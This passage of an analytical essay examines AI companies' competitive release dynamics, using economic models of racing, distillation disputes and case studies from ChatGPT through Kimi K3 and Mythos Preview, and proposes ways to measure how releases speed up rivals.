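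It also suggests that companies may cancel some of the benefit of preparation. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and companies keep the same research share, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But because the race is now less dangerous, they raise that share from 50% to 61%. The probability then rises to 66%, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement. This applies to preparation that makes the companies' own work safer, while other preparation, such as patching browsers, doesn't give them the same reason to speed up.

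### Sharing findings and selling access

Gan also considered what would happen if every company published all its capability findings immediately. All of them would then work from the same frontier and finish at the same time, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry and increase the danger for all of them, so its share of the benefit would be in proportion to its share of the danger. In the model, companies then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

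This seems to contradict Bostrom, who expected openness to make the race closer, but he was considering openness that leaves some advantages in place, so companies still compete to finish first. In Gan's ideal case nobody can finish first. Bostrom did recognise a milder form of the same incentive, writing that a general rule requiring openness might reduce research spending because companies would earn less from their own ideas. He thought it more plausible that progress would speed up if only one company chose to be more open.

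A company that sells access to its model is even further from Gan's ideal. Its customers get answers, while the company keeps the training methods, the failed experiments and the work on the next model. Rivals can recover some of this through distillation and their own research, but that takes time. The company has usually already gained a head start by using the model internally. By Gan's formula, a company three months ahead of two level rivals has a 38.5% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33.3% if all three are level, so it still has a reason to hurry. Selling access is also one of the main ways a company earns money from its lead.

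Publishing a model's weights comes closer to the ideal, but the developer can still keep its data and latest research private. Gan gives private research and publication delays as two reasons why real releases fall short. A third is that published findings reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. Ordinary releases can therefore help rivals catch up without removing the reward for being first.

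### When companies release

That reward doesn't last long for any one model. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical frontier version on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and has about 4% left after a year. Its share halves in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play.

To estimate where these versions' lost share goes, the researchers used older versions with unchanged prices as a baseline, assuming that those lose share only because the alternatives improve. On this basis, rivals' newer versions take about four fifths of the share a frontier version loses in its first year, or 76% to 90% with other reasonable comparison groups. The developer's own newer versions take between a tenth and a third.

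Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so versions that remained on sale earned roughly the same dollar revenue even as their share fell. Share matters more than revenue for competition, since it shows how quickly customers leave for something better.

The researchers estimate that an extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a version's odds of being chosen by a customer by about 15. Suppose three equal developers each have 27% of the market and other models have the rest. If one developer moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, its odds rise by a factor of e^(2.74 × 0.3), or about 2.3, and its share rises to 46%. It keeps the extra customers only until a rival releases a similar model.

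The theory that Zhang and colleagues built on these estimates explains why companies release models in steps. Each release has a fixed cost for testing, safety work and setting up the service. A tiny improvement attracts too few customers to cover it, so the company waits. Once the improvement is large enough, waiting costs more in lost sales than it adds. If Δ is the improvement at which the company releases and g is the yearly growth of its capability, the time between its releases is

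Δ / g.

Frontier capability grows by about 1.03 standard deviations a year. At that rate, a company that releases a model after every gain of 0.3 standard deviations would launch one about every 15 weeks. If three such companies took turns, customers would see a new frontier model every five weeks.

Expensive safety tests before release would make releases less frequent and the improvement in each one larger, because companies would wait for a bigger improvement before paying the higher fixed cost. Society would then have more time between releases but more change to absorb at each one. OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment favours small steps, so it is also an argument against rules that make each release expensive, unless the tests prevent enough harm to justify them.

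The theory takes the growth of capability as given, so delaying a release doesn't change when a company or its rivals reach their next level of capability. The theory can therefore explain when companies release models, but not whether releases speed up research.

Zhang and colleagues also found that companies release less often than would be best for customers and developers together, and that a cartel would release less often still. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper by Qi (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. In Qi's model, a product becomes better and safer the longer a company works on it, but the first of two companies to release gets more than half the market. Each company therefore releases too early for fear that the other will release first.

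Zhang and colleagues count customers' gains from getting better models sooner but leave out harm from the models. Qi includes harm but assumes that it falls as quality rises. That assumption fits a fault like excessive flattery, which more testing can fix, but not a skill like hacking, which becomes more dangerous as the model improves.

Qi also found that a compulsory waiting period before release would backfire. Suppose companies would release an AI model after 12 months of development, and the government requires them to wait three months after announcing that it is ready. In Qi's model, they announce at month 9 and still release at month 12, so the AI model gets three months less development. This happens only because development has to stop at the announcement. A company that could keep improving its safeguards during the wait would lose much less, and even one that couldn't could work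 on training its next model.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Anthropic slowed down alone in November 2026 when it decided to delay pretraining. The median estimate is that this postponed dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Even so, a delay of 42 days or more postpones them by less than a week, presumably because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and the later training run benefits. The estimate is for a delay in training, not in public release.

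The delay may be more useful as a signal to China. Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe will require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate.

In Gan's model, a much larger sacrifice by one of the three companies still achieves only part of what a common rule would.

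| Research share of the company that slows down | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | If all three slowed down equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes directly from the company that slows down. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%, because each company accounts for a third of the industry's danger in the model. The rivals' response lowers it by only four more percentage points.

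In Gan's model, how rivals respond depends on the value of the prize. With three companies, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is worth less than that. Gan's main example is exactly on the boundary, so the model gives little guidance about how rivals would react to a small step like Anthropic's.

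In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a company should slow down can depend on what its rivals intend to do. In one example, a company with a small lead slows to the pace of safety progress and lets its rival catch up. If the rival is willing to keep to that pace, both then continue safely. If the rival always races, the first company has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its expected profit is about 1.5% lower than if it had kept racing. That loss is small, but it makes slowing down a mistake if the company is sure that nobody will follow.

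A company that continues its research but holds back releases takes a different risk, because its products fall behind. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a leading developer that stopped releasing new models would lose share at 2.07 log points a year, which is about a fifth of its share in six weeks and 87% in a year. OpenRouter's customers switch easily, so the loss would probably be slower among large businesses with long contracts. Even if all the companies with closed models agreed to stop improving their products, each would still lose about 41% of its share to open-weight models in a year.

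When a company withholds a model, much of the revenue it gives up would go to its rivals, which can spend it on chips and researchers. The rivals also lose the chance to learn from the model's outputs. The more easily customers can switch, the more the extra revenue makes up for that loss.

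## Four launches and what rivals did next

Models of competition can't settle how real companies respond to a release, but past launches give some evidence. Dates alone can mislead, because a rival that ships a similar model a few weeks later may be reacting to the launch or may already have had its own model nearly ready. To tell which, we need to know what the launch made public, what rivals already had, what they shipped afterwards and what they would probably have shipped anyway.

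### ChatGPT, November 2022

ChatGPT made very little new technology public. It was a free chat interface to a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI published no weights and no detailed paper. Rivals mainly learned how many people wanted such a product.

Google already had a language model designed for conversation, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021. Since August 2022, it had let small groups of outsiders try the model in a restricted app. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left after failing to persuade Google to release a chatbot. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened one to the public in September 2022.

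Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to be more conservative than a start-up because it had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes. But on 21 December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. In January the newspaper reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, with a "green lane" to speed up internal reviews. Company slides also included a proposal to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept. This is unusually direct evidence of racing, because Google planned to shorten its checks in response to a competitor's product.

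Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened a waiting list to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, a language model Google had built before that launch, so ChatGPT had changed Google's willingness to release a chatbot much more than its ability to build one.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway. He has a reason to play down OpenAI's influence, but LaMDA's history makes the claim plausible. If he is right, ChatGPT brought Bard's launch forward by only a few months.

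The effect on Google's later models may have been larger. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been training separate large models. The combined group released Gemini that December, a year after ChatGPT. Google had already trained large models before ChatGPT, including the 540-billion-parameter PaLM in April 2022, so it would surely have built a successor anyway. But without ChatGPT, it might have split its chips and researchers between two groups for longer. GPT-4 had also come out a month before the merger, so the merger can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone.

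The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's leaders also feared a rival would launch a chatbot first, which was partly why they decided in mid-November to release one within weeks. Without ChatGPT, some other company would probably have released a good chatbot in 2023, but it might not have had the same effect. Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI's chatbot were both public before ChatGPT, and neither caused a code red at Google. Rivals reacted to ChatGPT's popularity, which depended on the product's quality as well as its public release.

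### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. The company wrote in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between the model and the best public ones had narrowed. Anthropic started selling access to selected businesses on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT's launch. In July, it opened a chat website to anyone in the United States or Britain.

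Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who later proposed adaptation buffers, examined this decision in *Decoding Intentions*, a report of October 2023 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wanted to know how companies and governments can make their stated intentions about AI believable. Anyone can claim to be careful, so a claim is more convincing if it costs something that a careless company would not pay. They distinguish four kinds of cost:

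| Kind of cost | How it makes a statement believable |
|---|---|
| Tying hands | The speaker will lose support or reputation by breaking a public commitment |
| Sunk costs | The speaker has already paid and can't get the money back |
| Instalment costs | The speaker commits to costs that continue into the future |
| Reducible costs | The speaker pays now but can recover the money later |

"Decoding Intentions" treated Anthropic's delay as an instalment cost, because the company gave up revenue for as long as Claude stayed off the market. The paper argued that waiting until another company had released a similar product showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that seemed to follow ChatGPT. It added that this signal was weakened because Anthropic explained the delay months afterwards, in the middle of a long document on its website, and hardly anyone noticed.

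Anthropic did not announce its delay, which is a serious weakness if the aim was to influence competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep to a slower pace only if each can see what the other is doing. OpenAI's leaders feared in November 2022 that someone else would launch first, and Anthropic's unannounced restraint could not calm that fear. The delay may still have postponed the race. If Anthropic had launched a popular chatbot in summer 2022, Google's code red might have come several months earlier.

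Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report, a study of how to signal restraint, appeared. According to the New York Times, Altman complained to her that it criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic, and the disagreement added to the tensions before the board briefly dismissed him that November.

Anthropic's policy of staying behind the public frontier didn't last long. In spring 2023, TechCrunch published parts of an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for others to catch up. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Some people thought Anthropic had promised never to advance the frontier. Anthropic made no such promise in the 2023 essay, though it wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

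Anthropic's restraint in 2022 therefore led to a delay of several months at best. Competitors didn't copy it, and Anthropic had much less to gain from holding back once ChatGPT was out.

### OpenAI o1, September 2024

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Unlike its predecessors, the model worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid this reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It did publish a few complete examples, and it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason and that the model's scores rose with both more training and more time spent reasoning.

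The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview, and Alibaba followed about a week later. Google released an experimental reasoning model on 19 December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 with its weights and a paper on how the company had trained it. Moonshot presented its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day. Hiding o1's reasoning had kept rivals from catching up for about four months.

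DeepSeek's papers show that it already had the most important parts. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published a reinforcement-learning method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). The method then gives answer i a score of

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is the answer's mark, m is the group's average mark and s is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

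Suppose the model gets 4 of 16 answers right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, no answer beats the average and the problem doesn't change the model. The method needs a large set of problems with checkable answers, but not a stronger model to imitate.

DeepSeek applied this method to its own general model, V3, to produce R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the 74.4% that DeepSeek listed for o1. The final training run took only 198 hours on 512 chips. Taboga cites a cost of about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement-learning stage, a small fraction of the base model's cost.

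DeepSeek could respond so quickly because it didn't have to train a new model from scratch, which had taken almost two months for V3. It could add a short stage of training to a model it was already developing. But the length of that final run doesn't include the time spent finding the right approach. DeepSeek's researchers also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and having the model search through many possible steps as a chess program searches through moves, but neither worked well at scale. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one of these techniques, and a detailed paper from OpenAI might have saved DeepSeek the time it spent on them.

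The release of o1 probably led DeepSeek and others to give research on long reasoning a higher priority. The R1 paper credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning. Flood Sung, a researcher on Kimi k1.5, wrote more explicitly that colleagues at Moonshot had seen long reasoning work over a year before o1, but the company had focused on handling long inputs because long outputs were slow and expensive. After o1, it changed course. Moonshot already had the idea but lacked confidence that it was worth the cost, and a rival's success can provide that confidence.

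#### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024, Microsoft security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. In exchanges with the journal's reviewers, DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3 was trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. Most developers since 2023, including DeepSeek, could hardly have avoided such text.

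The two accounts can both be partly true. People linked to DeepSeek may have collected answers from OpenAI's models and used them to improve V3 or other products. But o1's API didn't return its reasoning, so copying its answers could not have taught R1 the long reasoning that made it good at mathematics. R1-Zero's training also didn't use worked examples. Within days of R1's release, a Berkeley group reproduced the effect on a small scale for about $30 by teaching a small open model an arithmetic game.

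It is less clear whether the final version of R1 learned from OpenAI's models. Before its main reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained it on several thousand readable examples of reasoning. According to the January paper, some came from R1-Zero and others from models prompted to write detailed answers, but the paper didn't name all of those models. Even if some were OpenAI's, their examples would explain R1's polished writing better than its skill at mathematics.

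DeepSeek would probably have built a reasoning model without o1, since it had the method, the base model and a long-standing interest in mathematics. But it probably wouldn't have finished one by January 2025. We can't measure how much sooner R1 arrived, but Moonshot's experience suggests that a company can leave a promising idea alone for a year or more if nobody else has shown that it is worth pursuing.

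### Kimi K3, July 2026

Opus 5 and Google's new models followed K3 much faster than R1 followed o1. Moonshot released K3 through its apps and API on 16 July 2026. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 21 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Willison, 2026) reported that Opus 5 was leading the Artificial Analysis ranking of AI models, ahead of even Fable 5.

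Taboga describes these launches as competitive responses to K3. His paper is inconsistent about which model K3 had caught up with, naming Claude Opus 4.5 in one passage and Opus 4.8 in another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* confirms that Opus 4.8 was Opus 5's predecessor. The order of the launches is clear, but it doesn't show that K3 caused the other two.

#### What Anthropic could have changed in eight days

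Anthropic could not have built Opus 5 in response to K3. According to the system card Anthropic published the day Opus 5 launched, the model's knowledge ends in May 2026, two months before K3 came out. The company had already tried early versions internally and shared some with outside customers. Its researchers had examined summaries of more than a million training transcripts, and the UK's AI Security Institute had run its own tests.

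Before K3 came out, people outside Anthropic were also speculating that Opus 5 would launch soon. Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026), last updated on 15 July, the day before K3's release, reports that a developer posted screenshots on 8 July of an unknown model called "Claude Honeycomb EAP" in the coding tool Cursor. Nobody had confirmed that Honeycomb was Opus 5. The day after K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) listed Opus 5 among the systems that American companies were already building.

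Anthropic collected some of Opus 5's training data as late as July, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, so it could have made small changes late in development. Even a useful stage of reinforcement learning can take little more than a week, as R1-Zero's 198 hours did. But Anthropic would have had eight days to notice what K3 did well, prepare the training, run it, repeat its safety tests and launch the product. It probably didn't have K3's weights either, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gave 27 July as the latest date for publishing them, three days after Opus 5's launch.

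Anthropic could more easily have moved the launch date. The system card for Opus 5 has one detail that would fit a hurried launch. Anthropic was still setting up a live contest in which outsiders try to hijack the model with hidden instructions, though it had reported results from such a contest for earlier models. The missing results may have an ordinary explanation, such as a scheduling problem, and Anthropic ran many other tests of the same weakness.

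An Anthropic launch in the week after K3 wouldn't have been surprising anyway. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* noted that Opus 5 was the company's fourth model in less than two months. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June and Sonnet 5 on 30 June. For a random date between 28 May and 24 July, there was a 42% chance that Anthropic would release a new model within the next eight days.

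The same was true of the industry as a whole. *July 2026 AI Releases* (Sankrityayan, 2026) counted flagship or near-flagship models from four major developers and first models from two well-funded newcomers in that month alone. With so many launches, almost any release will seem to have provoked another, whether or not it did.

Rivals may also have known about K3 before 16 July. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot to launch model challenging Anthropic’s lead* relayed a report that the model would appear within days, and *Moonshot's Red Queen*, an essay on the company's position, says people could try an unnamed version two days early. This gave competitors slightly more time to rearrange their launches, but far too little to train a new model.

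#### Google's smaller models

Google's launch is an even weaker example of a response. Gemini 3.6 Flash is a revision of 3.5 Flash with knowledge up to March 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). It scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, while Moonshot had reported 67.3% for K3. The companies may have run the test differently, but Google was clearly not trying to retake the lead with this model.

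Google competed on price, charging $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, half of what Moonshot charged for K3. The previous version's output price was $9. A company can change a price overnight, so K3 could have influenced Google's pricing even though it couldn't have influenced Google's model. Anthropic kept Opus 5 at the same price as Opus 4.8.

A company can also respond within days by announcing a model before it is finished. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba showed a preview of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and promised to publish its weights. Alibaba must have spent months on the model, but it may have decided that week to show it early.

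### Do companies keep finished models in reserve?

These launches came so quickly that some commentators have suggested American companies keep trained models in reserve and release one whenever a competitor catches up. Taboga considers the sequence after K3 consistent with this idea but stresses that no public evidence confirms it.

The business case for such a reserve is that a leader able to answer any new competitor with a better model would make it less attractive to spend billions on catching up. The newcomer would pay for a frontier model, lead for a few days and then lose its customers again. The reserve would deter competitors only if they and their investors believed it existed.

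However, models on OpenRouter improve by about one standard deviation a year, so a model that a company holds back for three months loses roughly a quarter of a standard deviation of its advantage, nearly as much as the 0.3 that separated successive releases in the earlier example. The company also earns nothing from selling the model during those months.

*Moonshot's Red Queen* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models internally than they sell, but a model that works in the laboratory isn't necessarily ready to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that in a draft announcement of Mythos that leaked in March, Anthropic described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. The company still had to build filters against hacking and find enough chips to serve customers.

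Opus 5 doesn't look like a model that had been finished for months. Anthropic was still collecting data for it in July and described it in the risk assessment as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Google doesn't seem to have had a finished frontier model in reserve either. Its stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind schedule, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Google wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* that it was still testing 3.5 Pro with partners and had only begun pretraining Gemini 4. If it had a finished frontier model, the week after K3 would have been a good time to release it.

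A company could still hold a nearly finished model for a few weeks until a competitor's launch. That would cost much less than keeping a permanent reserve and be almost impossible for outsiders to detect. In that case, K3 might have led Anthropic to release Opus 5 sooner, slightly narrowing the gap between its internal and public models. Anthropic would already have had Opus 5, so K3's launch would have given it no new capability, although earlier sales could pay for more research.

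### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. Rivals had first learned about the model 12 days earlier, on 26 March, when Fortune reported the leaked draft and Anthropic acknowledged testing a model it called a "step change".

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking ability, on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement and four weeks after the leak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview.

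Mythos Preview later scored 6 out of 10, but with only ten attempts each, its lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. Its success on the institute's second simulation still suggests that Anthropic's model was somewhat better. The two were harder to separate on individual hacking tasks. Six of the institute's tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within a fixed limit on its output, while GPT-5.5 did so for five and solved the sixth once the institute removed the limit.

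OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.5 on Mythos Preview's answers, and 16 days, or even four weeks, was too little time to develop a model in response to the news, so OpenAI must already have been building GPT-5.5. The two companies had developed models with similar hacking abilities in parallel, much as several companies had chatbots before ChatGPT.

This makes sense if hacking ability comes mainly from being good at programming and at long tasks, which every frontier developer is trying to improve. Opus 5 supports that explanation. Anthropic avoided training it on hacking tasks, and it still came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, though it was far behind at exploiting them. AISI also notes that its 4.7-month doubling time for hacking is close to the 4.2 months implied by METR's results for software engineering. Withholding a model can keep its outputs from rivals without stopping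 them from making their own models better at programming.

The defenders' head start was therefore shorter than Anthropic might have hoped. The partners were the only outsiders with this level of ability for little more than two weeks between the announcement and GPT-5.5's release, plus whatever early access some had before that. OpenAI put its own safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public release didn't give attackers access to all of the model's abilities. But the defenders' advantage now depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as Anthropic's.

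Google followed on 21 July with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its small Flash model fine-tuned to find and fix vulnerabilities. Several copies work together inside a Google security tool, and Google reported that this system was competitive with frontier models on CyberGym, a common hacking benchmark. Google and AISI used different tests, so this result doesn't show that the system could match Mythos Preview on a complete network attack.

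Google had access to Mythos Preview as a partner, but there is no public evidence that this taught it how to build its own model. Mythos Preview more plausibly influenced how Google released that model. Google planned to give access only to governments and trusted partners so that defenders could fix serious flaws before attackers found them, which is very close to Anthropic's plan for Mythos Preview. A limited release can give competitors an example of caution, even if it can't prevent them from developing the same skill.

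Zhipu's GLM 5.3 is the hardest case to judge. By the end of September, Anthropic considered it a rival to Mythos at hacking. Public American models may well have helped Zhipu, but the company may also have given hacking a higher priority because of news about what Mythos could do. Nobody outside Zhipu can say how much difference that made.

### Lags and causes

The shortest lags in the table are some of the weakest evidence that a launch prompted a rival's release, because a company can't train and test a frontier model in a few days. Over several months, a rival could change its plans in response, but other causes could also explain its release. The lags are counted from the release of o1-preview for o1 and from the official announcement for Mythos Preview.

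| Launch | What a rival did | Lag | Case that the launch caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Anthropic began selling access to Claude | 104 days | Strong for the timing, none for the first model, which already existed |
| ChatGPT | Google opened Bard to the public | 111 days | Strong for the timing, weak for the technology |
| ChatGPT | Google released Gemini | 371 days | Moderate, since GPT-4 and earlier plans also mattered |
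| o1 | DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model | 69 days | Moderate for the timing, weak for the training method |
| o1 | DeepSeek released R1 | 130 days | Moderate for the timing, weak for the training method |
| Kimi K3 | Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5 days | Weak, and limited to timing and price |
| Kimi K3 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 | 8 days | Weak, and limited to timing |
| Mythos Preview | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | 16 days | Very weak, since OpenAI must have been building it already |
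| Mythos Preview | Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 105 days | Weak for the ability, moderate for the decision to limit access |
| Mythos Preview | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 rivalled it at hacking | Under 6 months | Unclear, since Zhipu could also learn from public models |

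## What evidence would settle the net effect

Measuring how a release affects competitors requires comparing their progress after it with the progress they would have made if the company had held the model back. Researchers can observe only one of these, so they need a substitute for the other. They could use, for example, a similar period without a release or a similar rival that the release didn't affect, but both are rare at the frontier.

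### Why launch dates are not enough

Rivals often make progress for the same reasons. If a faster chip reaches three companies in the same quarter, all three may release stronger models the following year, and the first release will seem to have prompted the others. Companies also plan models long before launch, as the four cases showed, and choose their dates with one another in mind. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's typical frontier release on OpenRouter came one week after a rival's, based on only eight Anthropic releases. Their figures imply that rivals released about eight such models a year, so random timing would give a typical gap of four to five weeks. Anthropic may have been responding to its rivals, or several companies may have had the same reasons to launch then.

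Zhang and colleagues also ran an event study of how an existing model's share of use changes when a rival releases a model that is better or only slightly worse. Over the next 12 weeks, the logarithm of the existing model's share fell by 0.84 on average, equivalent to losing 57% of its share. The average covers 9,324 pairings of an existing model with a release.

Incumbents' log shares were already falling by about 0.05 a week before the release, which would account for 0.60 of the 0.84 decline over 12 weeks. The remaining 0.24 can't be credited to one release, because an eight-week window contained three comparable releases on average, so the weeks after one release overlapped with the weeks before the next.

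Researchers would normally compare periods after a comparable release with quiet ones. In more than two years of data, Zhang and colleagues found only three windows in which no frontier incumbent faced a comparable release within two weeks, too few to serve as a control group. When they judged each incumbent separately, they found 310 quiet four-week windows. Log shares fell by 0.24 in those windows, almost as much as the 0.26 in the four weeks after a comparable release. But most of the quiet windows were for models far from the frontier, which may lose customers for other reasons.

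Zhang and colleagues found that an incumbent's loss over eight weeks was unrelated to how good the newcomer was or how much of the market it won. If each release caused the loss that followed it, stronger newcomers should have taken more from the incumbent. This doesn't mean that releases are harmless to incumbents, because releases overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to distinguish. Zhang and colleagues therefore based their conclusions about causes on which models gained the share that incumbents lost.

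The speed of research is harder to study than market share, which outsiders can see and which can change within weeks. The closest measure is how quickly a developer's lead shrinks. In 47 cases where a developer's own release moved it further ahead of the leading developers, its lead averaged 0.51 standard deviations of capability at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Zhang and colleagues estimate that such leads shrink by 0.74 log points a year, with a 90% interval from 0.17 to 1.42.

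All those leads began with a release, so we can't tell how quickly rivals would have caught up with a model they couldn't use. The interval is also so wide that if withholding models halved the rate to 0.37, we probably couldn't detect the difference.

### Tests of how releases help rivals

A rival's plans are a better starting point than its launch dates for estimating how much another company's release sped it up. The last roadmap it wrote before the release is a forecast of what it would have done otherwise, as long as we allow for ordinary delays. Suppose its training runs usually slip by a month each quarter, but in the quarter after the release it brings the next run forward by two weeks. The release then seems to have sped the rival up by about six weeks.

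If rivals started training earlier and increased their computing budgets in response to a launch, that would support critics who say releases speed up competitors. If a rival changed only its release date, the launch affected what the public could use but not what the rival could build. Surprise launches would be the most informative, because a rival that expects a launch may change its plans beforehand.

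A company can measure much of the effect of distillation before it releases a model. It could train two identical student models, one on answers from its new model and the other on answers from the best model already on sale. The difference between the students' scores estimates how much the release would help distillers. If the scores differ by 3 points on a test where frontier models gain 2 points a month, the release would save a distiller about a month and a half on that skill. If the students do equally well, withholding the model would do little to slow distillers.

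Cutting off access provides a second test. If Anthropic's new defences reduce the data that distillers collect by 90% or more, the companies that relied most on Claude should slow down compared with the others. The slowdown should appear first in the skills they were collecting, such as coding. An equal slowdown in other skills would suggest a different cause, such as a shortage of chips. If the heavy users keep pace in coding, either Claude's outputs mattered little or the companies found another supplier. To tell which, researchers would also need other American developers' access records.

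Researchers could test whether rivals learn from seeing what is possible by comparing rivals' progress on skills that a developer reveals with their progress on skills it keeps private. Before a launch, the developer would give an auditor a sealed list of the skills in which its new model had improved most. It would then announce and offer only some of them, ideally chosen at random. Faster progress by rivals on the announced skills would support the claim that demonstrating a skill helps competitors, while equal progress on both would suggest that the demonstration made little difference. The skills would have to be fairly independent, since a rival that improves at programming will probably improve at hacking too.

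Public rankings already provide weaker evidence. Raman and colleagues found that a developer that trailed the leader by 10 more points in a category gained 4.8 more points there with its next release. After separating the developer's own weakness from the leader's strength, they found that developers caught up mainly where they were weak, not where a rival was unusually strong. This looks more like companies fixing their own faults than copying a rival's breakthrough, though Raman and colleagues warn that causes are hard to identify because competition and development influence each other.

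The best evidence of a launch's effect on investment is what people wrote when they made their decisions, such as dated board minutes, investors' memos and chip orders, because a launch can seem more decisive in hindsight. Funding rounds already under negotiation when ChatGPT came out would be especially useful, since the company and the investors stayed the same while the news changed. If investors raised their offers and developers spent the extra money on training, the critics would be right that the launch sped up development through investment. If the money went to companies building services on existing models, or replaced money that developers would have raised elsewhere, the launch did little to bring stronger models closer.

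### The interruptions of June and July 2026

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes conditions for some people and not others, much as a researcher might. The US government created two possible ones in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards.

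The interruption ended in stages. In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The government meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it to a small set of approved customers in the last full week of June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It released the model to the public in July.

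The best data on the withdrawal come from software developers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. It measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a program) accepted within a week.

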